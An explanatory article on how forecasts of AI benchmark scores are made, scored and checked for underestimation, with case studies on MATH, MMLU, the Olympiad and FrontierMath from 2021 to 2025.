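# Forecasts of AI benchmark scores and how often they are too low

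## What a benchmark forecast is and how its error is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark forecast predicts the best score that any AI system will have reached on those tasks by a given date. In a survey run around the end of 2024, the median forecast was that the best system would solve 40% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark.

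A benchmark forecast predicts what score AI will reach on a benchmark by a given date. It can therefore be marked right or wrong, while most predictions about AI are too vague for that. Enough benchmark forecasts made since 2021 have come due for researchers to ask whether they tend to be too low. The answer depends a good deal on what the forecasters were predicting and what counts as a miss.

### The parts of a forecasting question

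The question behind the 40% is also the title of a Manifold betting market on the same outcome, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* The answer depends mostly on the conditions listed under the question.

The benchmark should stay the same between forecast and outcome, but often it does not. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, their account of the survey, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) tied their question on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, to the tasks as first published in August 2024. A later Manifold market on Tier 4, the smaller and harder part of FrontierMath, will instead use an updated version if Epoch AI issues one of comparable difficulty. Sometimes no rule can settle the question, and the Tier 4 part of Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September 2026?* was annulled.

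Respondents usually see a baseline next to the question, the best score at the time, which helps them extrapolate but can also mislead them. The baseline for Cybench was 35%, although a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. Binksmith and colleagues did not know of that result while the survey was open. The baseline for FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24% partway through the survey, when OpenAI announced its o3 model, so the median forecast of 40% combines answers from people who saw different baselines. The 24% also came from OpenAI's own testing, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's runs, in which o3 scored about 18.7%, so anyone who relied on the 24% started about five points too high.

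The deadline and the source of resolution (the person or page whose figure settles the question) also matter. Scores jump when a developer announces a new model, so moving the deadline by a few weeks can change the outcome a lot. Choosing a developer's figure over an independent one can too. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, note that when a question is ambiguous, forecasters with opposed views can each claim to have been more accurate. They wrote detailed criteria for every question in their panel and still had to drop one because too many people had misread it.

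Rules on tools and attempts can change the outcome more than any of this. Manifold's conditions permit tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run code and check its work. They cap the computing cost at the wages a human would earn for the same task. They exclude "PASS@k" results, where an automatic grader picks the best of k attempts, because mathematicians do not get several answers checked before choosing one. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that, as of October 2025, the best single run had solved 29% of FrontierMath problems, while 57% had been solved by some model on at least one run. A question without a rule on attempts could have resolved at either number.

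The rules for which results count can differ even within one survey. Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, because it was the best of five attempts. But on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they accepted a result that was the best of 128 attempts and cost less than human labour.

Forecasts also take different forms. A median gives the middle of the forecast but not its spread, which quantiles show. Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions, had a question of the same title (2024) that at one point showed a median of 65.7% with quartiles of 52.0% and 78.5%, from 15 forecasters. This means one chance in four of a score below 52.0%, and one in four of a score above 78.5%. The Manifold market instead split the range into six bands, each with its own probability. The median lies where the probabilities,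 added from the lowest band up, reach one half.

A yes/no question tests a forecast at only one point in the range of possible scores. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved No, as it would have whether the best score was 41% or 84%. In a date question, forecasters instead predict when a fixed achievement will happen. Until it happens, the only possible check is whether the median predicted date has passed.

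### Who forecasts, and how many answers become one

Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. They usually qualified by ranking among the most accurate 2% in one year of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Domain experts are chosen for their professional knowledge. Murphy and colleagues asked 60 superforecasters, 339 experts and about 1,400 members of the US public the same questions. They defined "expert" broadly, to include 76 computer scientists, 76 people who worked in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who worked on policy.

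Anyone can answer an open survey, and the 421 people behind the 40% figure came mainly through posts on X and a newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of them had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median is informative, but it can't be taken as the view of the field.

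In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at $0.30, the market's probability is about 30%. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared markets with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. Using data from the IARPA tournament, they found the two systems statistically tied. Who took part mattered much more, as small crowds of elite forecasters beat ordinary crowds three times their size. The questions were geopolitical, though, and it is not obvious how far this advantage carries over to forecasts of AI scores on mathematics problems.

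The 40% is the median of the forecasters' medians, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains. A few extreme answers hardly move it, but it ignores how sure each forecaster was. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), using 530 experts' judgments, report in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that combining experts' whole distributions before taking the median gives better point predictions. Polls may also give more weight to people with good records, or move an averaged probability away from 50% on the grounds that averaging makes a group look less sure than its information warrants.

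If the middle half of a panel's medians runs from 60% to 80%, that range describes disagreement between forecasters. It is easy to mistake for an interval that someone expects to contain the outcome. Murphy and colleagues build a pooled distribution that includes both this disagreement and the uncertainty each forecaster stated. They attribute 51% of the total variation to disagreement and 49% to stated uncertainty.

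### The measures

Write y for the outcome and m for the median forecast. The simplest measure is

signed error = y − m

A positive error in a score forecast means the forecast was too low. The sign is reversed for dates, so if an event happens three years before the median forecast date, the error is −3 years, which also means the forecaster underestimated progress.

Signed error ignores how confident the forecaster was. The probability that the forecast gave to a score at least as high as the actual one is a better measure of surprise. This is written P(Y ≥ y), where Y is the uncertain score being forecast and y is the actual score. A value near 50% means the score was close to the forecast median, and a value of 1% means the forecaster thought a score that high was very unlikely. When only a few quantiles of the forecast are available, calculating this probability requires assuming a shape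 for the rest of the distribution, so the result is rough in the tails.

For intervals the basic measure is coverage:

coverage = (number of intervals that contain the outcome) / (number of intervals)

Good 80% intervals should contain the outcome about 80% of the time over many questions. This percentage is much less informative when many people forecast one question, because all their intervals are tested against the same outcome. In the 2025 FrontierMath case, Epoch AI found that 76.5% of 132 valid intervals contained the outcome, but a different outcome could have made many of them miss.

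Judging forecasts by coverage alone also favors overly wide intervals. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of language models' numerical forecasts, notes that an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity never misses. The usual remedy is the interval score, where lower is better. For an 80% interval from l to u, the score is the width u − l plus ten times any distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

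Pinball loss does the same job for a single quantile. Let q be the forecast for the quantile at level τ, so that τ is 0.5 for the median and 0.9 for the upper end of an 80% interval. Then

loss = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q

loss = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

At τ = 0.9, the loss per point is nine times as large for an outcome above q as for one below it, which pushes the forecaster to set q high. The forecaster minimizes the expected loss by choosing q so that they believe the probability of a result at or below it is exactly τ. Averages of this loss give more weight to the middle of the distribution, and *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021), a study of electricity demand, warns that scores for tail quantiles alone are too noisy to tell forecasting systems apart.

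For yes/no questions the standard measure is the Brier score. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, define it as

Brier score = (f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some authors, Atanasov and colleagues among them, use a version that runs from 0 to 2, which doubles every figure. If the forecaster truly believes p but states f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), and only f = p makes the first term vanish. Rules on which honesty is the best policy in this sense are known as proper scoring rules. Pinball loss and the interval score belong to the same family.

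None of these losses shows whether a forecast was too low or too high. At the median, pinball loss is the same for a forecast ten points too low as for one ten points too high. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, found that the continuous ranked probability score, which averages pinball loss over all quantile levels, is insensitive to location bias, the tendency to err in one direction. Checking whether forecasts tend to be too low therefore requires keeping the signed errors as well.

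Last comes skill, the comparison with a no-change forecast, which predicts that today's best score b will still stand at the deadline:

skill = 1 − |y − m| / |y − b|

A perfect median has a skill of 1, and a forecast no better than predicting no change has a skill of 0. Beating 0 is easy for benchmarks. A best score cannot fall under fixed rules, so almost any forecast of moderate progress will have a skill above 0 once some progress occurs.

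### Why ten points are not always ten points

A ten-point gain in a benchmark score is a larger relative change near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Going from 5% to 15% triples the number of problems a system solves, and going from 85% to 95% cuts its failures to a third. Going from 50% to 60% increases the number of problems solved by only a fifth and reduces failures by a fifth. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, so a forecast of 95% can be at most five points too low, however poor the reasoning behind it.

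The logit corrects for this. For a score p, written as a fraction,

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

The logit of a score is −2.94 at 5%, zero at 50% and +2.94 at 95%. The step from 5% to 15%, or from 85% to 95%, is 1.21 on this scale, while the step from 50% to 60% is 0.41. Because the logit always rises with the score, the median score converts to the median logit, and a proper scoring rule stays proper after the conversion. *QuantSightBench* relies on the same property when it takes logarithms to keep questions with large numbers from outweighing the rest.

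Logits can exaggerate small differences near 0% and 100%. On a benchmark of 300 problems, going from 1% to 2% means solving three more problems, but it raises the logit by 0.70, more than going from 50% to 60% does. Near 100%, a few wrong answer keys can distort the logit similarly. Logits also don't suit benchmarks such as RE-Bench, where scores can exceed 1, the score of a human engineer's reference solution. It seems best to report both points and logits, and to distrust a conclusion that holds in only one of them.

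### One invented forecast, two outcomes

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 20%, and a forecaster predicts a later score with a median of 40% and an 80% interval from 25% to 60%. The ends of the interval are the 10% and 90% quantiles. Two possible outcomes are 41% and 75%.

| Measure | Outcome 41% | Outcome 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error, in points | +1 | +35 |
| Signed error, in logits | +0.04 | +1.50 |
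| Probability given to a result at least this high | about 47% | about 1% to 2% |
| Inside the 80% interval? | yes | no |
| Interval score | 35 | 185 |
| Pinball loss at the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles | 1.6, 0.5, 1.9 | 5.0, 17.5, 13.5 |
| Mean pinball loss | 1.3 | 12.0 |
| Brier score on "Will it reach 60%?" | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Skill against no change | 0.95 | 0.36 |

For the 75% outcome, the interval score is the interval's width of 35 points plus ten times the 15 points by which the outcome exceeded the upper end, which gives 185. The pinball loss at the 90% quantile is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. The Brier score requires a yes/no question, such as whether the outcome will reach 60%. An upper end of 60% implies a 10% chance that it will, and it did, so the Brier score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81.

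The probability of a result of 75% or higher is the only imprecise number, because the three quantiles show only that it is below 10%. A normal curve fitted in logits to the upper half of the forecast gives 0.9%, and a logistic curve, which has fatter tails, gives 1.7%.

For the 75% outcome, the forecast missed by 35 points, but its skill is still positive because the no-change forecast missed by 55. Any median between 20% and 100% would have beaten the no-change forecast.

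### A low median, a narrow interval, or bad luck

A forecast is usually called an underestimate if its median is below the score reached. Both outcomes in the table meet this definition. So does a real forecast of 40% for a score that turned out to be 40.7%, though few people would call an error of 0.7 percentage points a failure.

Even the 75% outcome has several possible explanations. The median may have been too low. A forecast with a median of 60% and the same width in logits would have had an interval from 43% to 77%, which contains the result. Or the median may have been a fair reading of the evidence and the interval too narrow. An interval from 15% to 80% around a median of 40% would also have contained the result. The forecast may also have been sound and the outcome rare. A calibrated forecaster, whose stated probabilities match how often things happen, should still see one outcome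 in ten land above the upper end of an 80% interval.

It takes several forecasts to distinguish medians that are too low from intervals that are too narrow. Suppose that, on ten questions, five outcomes are above the median and five below, with two above the intervals and two below them. The intervals look too narrow, but the medians look fine. If eight of the ten outcomes are above the median but nine are inside the interval, the medians are more likely to be the problem. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) separates the two checks into quantile coverage (the share of outcomes below a given quantile) and interval coverage.

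Outcomes exceed well-calibrated medians half the time, so a single underestimate is weak evidence that a forecaster is biased. It is only 1.6 times as likely from a forecaster whose medians are too low on 80% of questions as from a well-calibrated one. Eight underestimates in ten are about 7 times as likely if the questions are independent, but benchmark questions from the same year are not. The size of a miss also matters. A calibrated forecaster should see a result as far out as the invented 75% only once or twice in a hundred questions, so even one is reason to re-examine how the forecast was made.

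## Forecasts of MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad, 2021 to 2025

A contest that opened in August 2021 produced two misses of roughly this kind in its first year. At least some of the forecasts from two other exercises, one begun in 2019 and one held in 2022, can now be checked too. Nearly all of the forecasts in these three exercises date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of the scores they concern belong to GPT-4 and earlier models. Scores on the benchmarks are now close to the maximum. For example, Metaculus resolved Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021) at 94.8%.

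### What the tests measure

MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) explains that a system must produce a final answer, such as a fraction, which a program checks for an exact match. The problems are not multiple choice, so guessing earns almost nothing. When the benchmark came out, the best model solved about 7% of the problems. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, the computer science undergraduates who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. The 2021 paper reports that accuracy rose only slowly as models grew, and concludes that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models.

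MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam on subjects from high-school to professional level. Many of its questions come from practice tests, such as those for US graduate-school admission. Random guessing scores about 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% when the benchmark appeared in September 2020. The mark for expert performance is 89.8%, which corresponds to the 95th percentile of human test takers in each subject.

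*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) introduced a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension. Its passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than typical models of the time could process. People who had read the whole passage wrote the questions, and annotators with limited time could answer only half of them, so skimming is not enough. The baseline models scored 55.4% and humans 93.5%.

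The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the best pre-university students, who must write full proofs. Forecasters predicted the year in which an AI system would first win gold.

### The first year of Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose group had released MATH, commissioned the 2021 contest from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The deadlines were 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*). For each deadline, forecasters submitted a probability distribution for the best score on four benchmarks. Besides MATH and MMLU, these were Something-Something v2, which tests whether a system recognises what happens in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how often a system correctly classifies small images that have been altered to mislead it.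 Between 60 and 70 people took part. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over the four years.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Error, in points | Error, in logits | Place in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 | far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 | far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
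| Something-Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 | upper part, inside the interval |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 | lower part, inside the interval |

Four independent, well-calibrated 90% intervals would produce two or more misses about 5% of the time. These four were not independent, because better language models drove the scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than the 5% suggests. The one overestimate was for robustness to deliberate deception. Steinhardt found the contrast somewhat worrying because it suggested that safety-related properties were improving more slowly than capabilities, though a single benchmark is weak evidence for that.

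The MATH forecast was poor by almost any measure. Forecasters thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their median had a skill of only 0.13, meaning its error was about an eighth smaller than that of a forecast of no change from 6.9%. On MMLU, where the starting score was 44%, the median had a skill of 0.56. It predicted more than half of the year's progress, although the actual score fell outside the forecast interval.

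The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous best score was about 7%, so if the paper had appeared one day later, the MATH forecast would have been nearly six points too high instead of the largest underestimate in the contest.

Even with the delay, the forecasts would soon have been too low. In 2021 the forecasters also predicted 21% for June 2023, when the best score was 69.6%. They predicted 52% for June 2025, but Metaculus had already put the best score at 94.8% by the start of that year. These later errors come from the same forecasters with the same information, so they are not new evidence of bias, but they do show that the error on MATH was not just a matter of timing.

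Steinhardt found the forecasts aggressive. He wrote in 2021 that the prediction of more than 50% by 2025 had changed his own expectations a lot, and that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half of the problems. The paid forecasters expected faster progress than Steinhardt, a professor who had helped build the benchmark, and their forecasts were still far too low. Steinhardt believed that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress, but nobody seems to have found other machine-learning researchers' predictions from the time.

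The contest may simply have had weak forecasters. The average payout was about $20 per question, Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be, and the questions may have been too different from the geopolitical ones that forecasters usually answer. The published predictions of Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster, help to check this. He thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would have landed above his 95th percentile even if the interface had let him enter any distribution. The limit mattered more for his MMLU forecast, where he gave a 40% chance that a wider setting would have brought the result inside his 90% interval.

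For the other check, Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its record and its interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast MATH for 2026. The group could give its distribution any shape. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that 2026 forecast. So low pay and a restrictive interface can't explain the miss on MATH, but they may explain part of the miss on MMLU.

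### The second year

On 17 July 2022, after the first results came in, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. They can be compared with the Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day and with those of Hypermind's forecasters, whose question closed four weeks later. The best scores by June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH, from a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics, and 86.4% on MMLU, from GPT-4.

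Steinhardt's forecast was slightly too high on MATH, where the result fell at his 41st percentile, and somewhat too low on MMLU, where it fell at his 66th. Metaculus expected a little more progress than he did, and he judged its forecasts slightly better than his own. Hypermind did well on MATH, with a narrower distribution that contained the result, but the MMLU result was far outside its distribution for the second year running. Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5% in July 2022, when Steinhardt pointed out that combining two already published methods would give about 74.2%.

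Metaculus, the crowd that Steinhardt ranked highest, later clearly overestimated performance on MATH, a capability benchmark. The final distribution shown for its question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* had a median of 76.3% and quartiles of 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was 69.6%, which is 6.7 points below the median and just under the lower quartile.

Whether that forecast was too high or too low depended on the contest's rules. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the source of the 69.6% score, also reported a method that scored about ten points higher, but the contest disqualified it because the researchers had trained it on data that the rules excluded. If that result had counted, the best score would have been close to 80%, and the median forecast of 76.3% would have been too low. A similar dispute soon arose over the 84.3% that GPT-4 scored using a code interpreter.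 One commenter argued that the problems were meant to be solved without a calculator and that the human comparison scores came from people without one. Another found no such restriction in the Metaculus question.

Steinhardt had also written down why he expected scores to rise, so readers can check his reasoning as well as his numbers. For MATH, he had listed several likely improvements and could easily imagine a combined gain of 14 points. The actual gain was about 18 points. He roughly attributed 11 points to a larger model with better and longer training and 8 to further training on step-by-step solutions, then subtracted one because the new system had seen less mathematical text than Minerva. His original reasoning was only partly right, because he had forgotten that later models would train on more data and that a new model could be worse than its predecessor in some respects.

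Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself joint first overall. The AI experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a larger exercise held in the same year, came next, then the tournament's superforecasters, and then Hypermind. Steinhardt was ranking his own forecasts along with the others, and the ranking rests on two benchmarks. He could judge the tournament's participants only provisionally because they had forecast 2024 instead of 2023. Still, the ranking changed his view of researchers, whom he had considered worse than the paid forecasters a year earlier. He suggested that his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the new numbers came from people who had volunteered formal predictions and put some effort into them.

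Planned Obsolescence describes two surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that asks machine-learning experts when AI will reach certain milestones. In 2016, the experts' predictions were too early for games and robotics and too late for language. In mid-2022, they expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did so within months. These milestones are less exact than benchmark scores, but the results suggest that Steinhardt's good forecasts in the second year did not reflect a general improvement among machine-learning researchers.

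### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

Steinhardt's contest had only four benchmarks. The AI Progress tournament, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, had 111 questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. These covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of research papers in particular subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Their forecast horizons ranged from six months to more than six years, and each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters.

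To test for bias, Prieto took the combined Metaculus forecast when each question closed and calculated the probability it gave to a result at or below the actual one. Over many questions, unbiased forecasts should produce values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values bunched near 1 mean that progress was usually faster than forecast, and values bunched near 0 mean that it was usually slower. Prieto reversed the scale for questions where lower numbers are better, such as those on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text.

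Over all the questions, the values were spread evenly enough that he found no evidence of bias, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, while forecasts of hardware and publication counts were too high. Economic indicators also came in slightly below forecast, but chance could explain the gap. In a regression, benchmarks differed significantly from each of the other subjects, with p-values below 0.01. A second test compared confidence intervals, and those for economics and benchmarks overlapped slightly.

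The same crowd underestimated progress on tests but overestimated growth in papers and supercomputers, which is evidence that forecasters are not too cautious about everything to do with AI. Prieto thought this could mean that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tasks while attention and economic effects lag.

He doubted that interpretation. Some of the hardware questions concerned the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Most of the questions also resolved before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results.

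Forecasts of "compute" probably should not be treated as a single category in any case. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate in 2023 and expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. A crowd's forecasts can be too high for supercomputer rankings but too low for spending by AI companies, so Prieto's result for hardware can't be assumed to apply to all the inputs to AI.

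The forecasts in the tournament were also not very accurate. Prieto measured them with a logarithmic score, on which higher is better and a forecast spread evenly over the permitted range gets 0. The average was 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. About 30% of the forecasts did no better than the even spread, despite the prize money. Prieto suggested that either the questions were unusually hard or forecasters had worked on them less carefully.

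Accuracy did not vary clearly with the number of forecasters or with how far ahead they were forecasting. The largest misses had no obvious common cause. Prieto did not regard them as near misses, and none resembled the 2022 MATH question, whose outcome depended on a last-minute paper. When a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. The errors therefore came partly from intervals that were too narrow, as well as from medians that were biased in one direction.

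Other analyses of Metaculus do not show a stable bias. A mix of strong forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier set of AI questions from late 2019 and early 2020. Prieto found no evidence of bias in their answers to the 34 questions that had resolved, but there were too few to split by subject. The larger tournament also looked unbiased until he split it, so the earlier result is weak evidence about benchmark forecasts.

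### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most informative of the three exercises compared experts and superforecasters on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as many shorter-term indicators. They worked alone at first, then in groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts for a second round of debate. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and rewarded arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

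In their first answers in the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time these answers were due. Steinhardt attributed this to their failure to anticipate Minerva, and thought that the experts may have done better simply because they heard of it in time. Participants could later learn from the results of his contest, which one of them cited as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%.

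By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
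| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The institute describes the benchmark figures only as probabilities of "the achieved outcomes". This most naturally means the probability of a score at least as high as the one reached, because a forecast spread over a continuous range gives almost no probability to any exact score. If so, both groups thought each of the four outcomes was less likely than not, and the superforecasters were much further off.

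The 21.4% probability for MATH does not match the score Metaculus recorded for the start of 2025. That score, 94.8%, was almost exactly at the experts' 95th percentile, which would imply a probability of about 5%. The tournament may have settled its question at a lower score, for instance because it used an earlier date in 2024. Or the institute may have averaged individual experts' probabilities, in which case a few experts who expected very high scores could have pulled the average up. Either way, the 21.4% should not be combined with the Metaculus result as though both described the same event.

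The experts did not do badly on the three benchmarks, since outcomes with a probability of 21%, 25% or 43% are not rare. But all three scores were higher than the experts thought most likely, which counts against them. The superforecasters' probabilities of 9.3% and 7.2% are harder to excuse. However, all of these results came from improvements in the same language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to several.

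Participants had forecast the year in which an AI would win gold at the Olympiad, so the 8.6% and 2.3% are best read as the probabilities of gold by 2025. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025, less than three years after the tournament closed. Forecasts on Metaculus were also too late. After the 2022 MATH result, a reader of Steinhardt's blog noted that the expected date on a Metaculus question about the same achievement had moved from about ten years away to about seven, which still put it around 2029.

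### How equal accuracy fits with large misses

On average, the experts gave the four AI outcomes more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy over the 38 resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

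Forecasts about climate technology help to explain why the two groups were similarly accurate overall. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. In both cases the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, as they had with AI. It looks as if the superforecasters stayed closer to the present state of the world, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on these two climate questions.

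Over the 38 questions, individual participants did not beat two simple rules: a no-change forecast and an extrapolation of the current trend. This result sounds worse than it is, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. If a forecaster gives such an event a 3% chance and the no-change rule gives it 0%, the rule scores slightly better. Other questions were about slow-moving quantities, for which it is hard to improve on last year's value or trend.

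A no-change forecast would have done badly on MATH. It would have put the best score in 2024 at about 50%, while the experts' median forecast was 80%. The experts' forecast was closer for any result above 65%, a level the best score had passed by June 2023. So although the rules did well over the whole set of questions, they would not necessarily have predicted AI scores better than people did. The superforecasters' overall accuracy also does not show that they were reliable on AI, because the AI questions were a minority of the 38 and behaved differently from most of the rest.

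The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median removes errors that differ from person to person, but it could do little to correct the AI forecasts, where most participants had erred in the same direction.

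## How FrontierMath is built and scored, and what AI systems have reached

As scores on MATH approached their maximum, Epoch AI released a much harder test, FrontierMath, in November 2024. It now has 338 problems, ranging from hard undergraduate mathematics to research questions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a researcher in the right field typically needs several hours for one problem, and several days for the hardest. The best score was under 2% at launch, and less than two years later it was nearly 100% on the hardest part. Some of that rise came from changes to the test and to how people run it, which matters when judging a forecast by the score.

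### Writing and reviewing the problems

More than 60 mathematicians from over a dozen countries wrote the original problems, according to the systems-analysis.ru encyclopedia entry *FrontierMath*. Each problem had to be new, so that it could not be in any model's training data, and had to have a definite answer that a program could check. The mathematicians submitted the answer, a full solution and, where needed, a checking script. Another mathematician then reviewed the submission blind. Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems and keeps the rest private.

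The need for checkable answers influenced the choice of subjects. Number theory and combinatorics, where difficult questions often have whole-number answers, account for about 34% of the subject tags in the version that the original paper analysed.

Tier 1 is roughly advanced undergraduate or competition level, Tier 2 is graduate level and Tier 3 is early research level. The completed set of 300 problems was about 20% Tier 1, 40% Tier 2 and 40% Tier 3. Tier 4 added 50 more problems in mid-2025, which were written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers and can take experts weeks to solve. Problem writers also estimated how much background a problem requires, how long an expert would need to find the main idea, and how long to carry it out. These estimates are judgments that nobody has calibrated by experiment.

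### Scoring without a proof

A model answers by writing a short Python function that returns a mathematical object, often a whole number but sometimes a formula or a matrix. A program compares the object with the reference answer or tests whether it meets the problem's conditions. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the standard setup, in which the model can run Python code while it works. The model can use up to one million tokens, but must submit an answer once it has used 660,000.

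The program checks only the answer, so a model can compute a few small cases, notice a pattern and submit the answer it suggests without proving anything. Epoch AI asked authors to write problems whose answers someone would have less than about a 1% chance of guessing without doing most of the work. This requirement protects better against blind guesses than educated ones.

Some authors have seen this happen with their own problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, who works on analytic combinatorics, judged the solutions to two of his problems valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes another case, in which GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Shortcuts can also fail, and one author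 thinks models get his problem wrong because they make a plausible assumption and never try to prove it.

A FrontierMath score therefore measures how often a system finds the right answer to a hard problem. It is weaker evidence that the system could write a proof.

### How human teams did

The human results come from one competition at MIT in 2025, described in Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems from Tiers 1–3, with internet access but no AI tools. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and most teams solved between 13% and 26%. Combined, the teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved 22%, and at least one team had also solved each of those problems.

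The 19% is probably too low as a measure of what experts can do, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects. The 35% is too generous, because it is based on up to eight human attempts at a problem and only one by o4-mini. People would probably do much better with a few days, since participants who answered a survey had spent only about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

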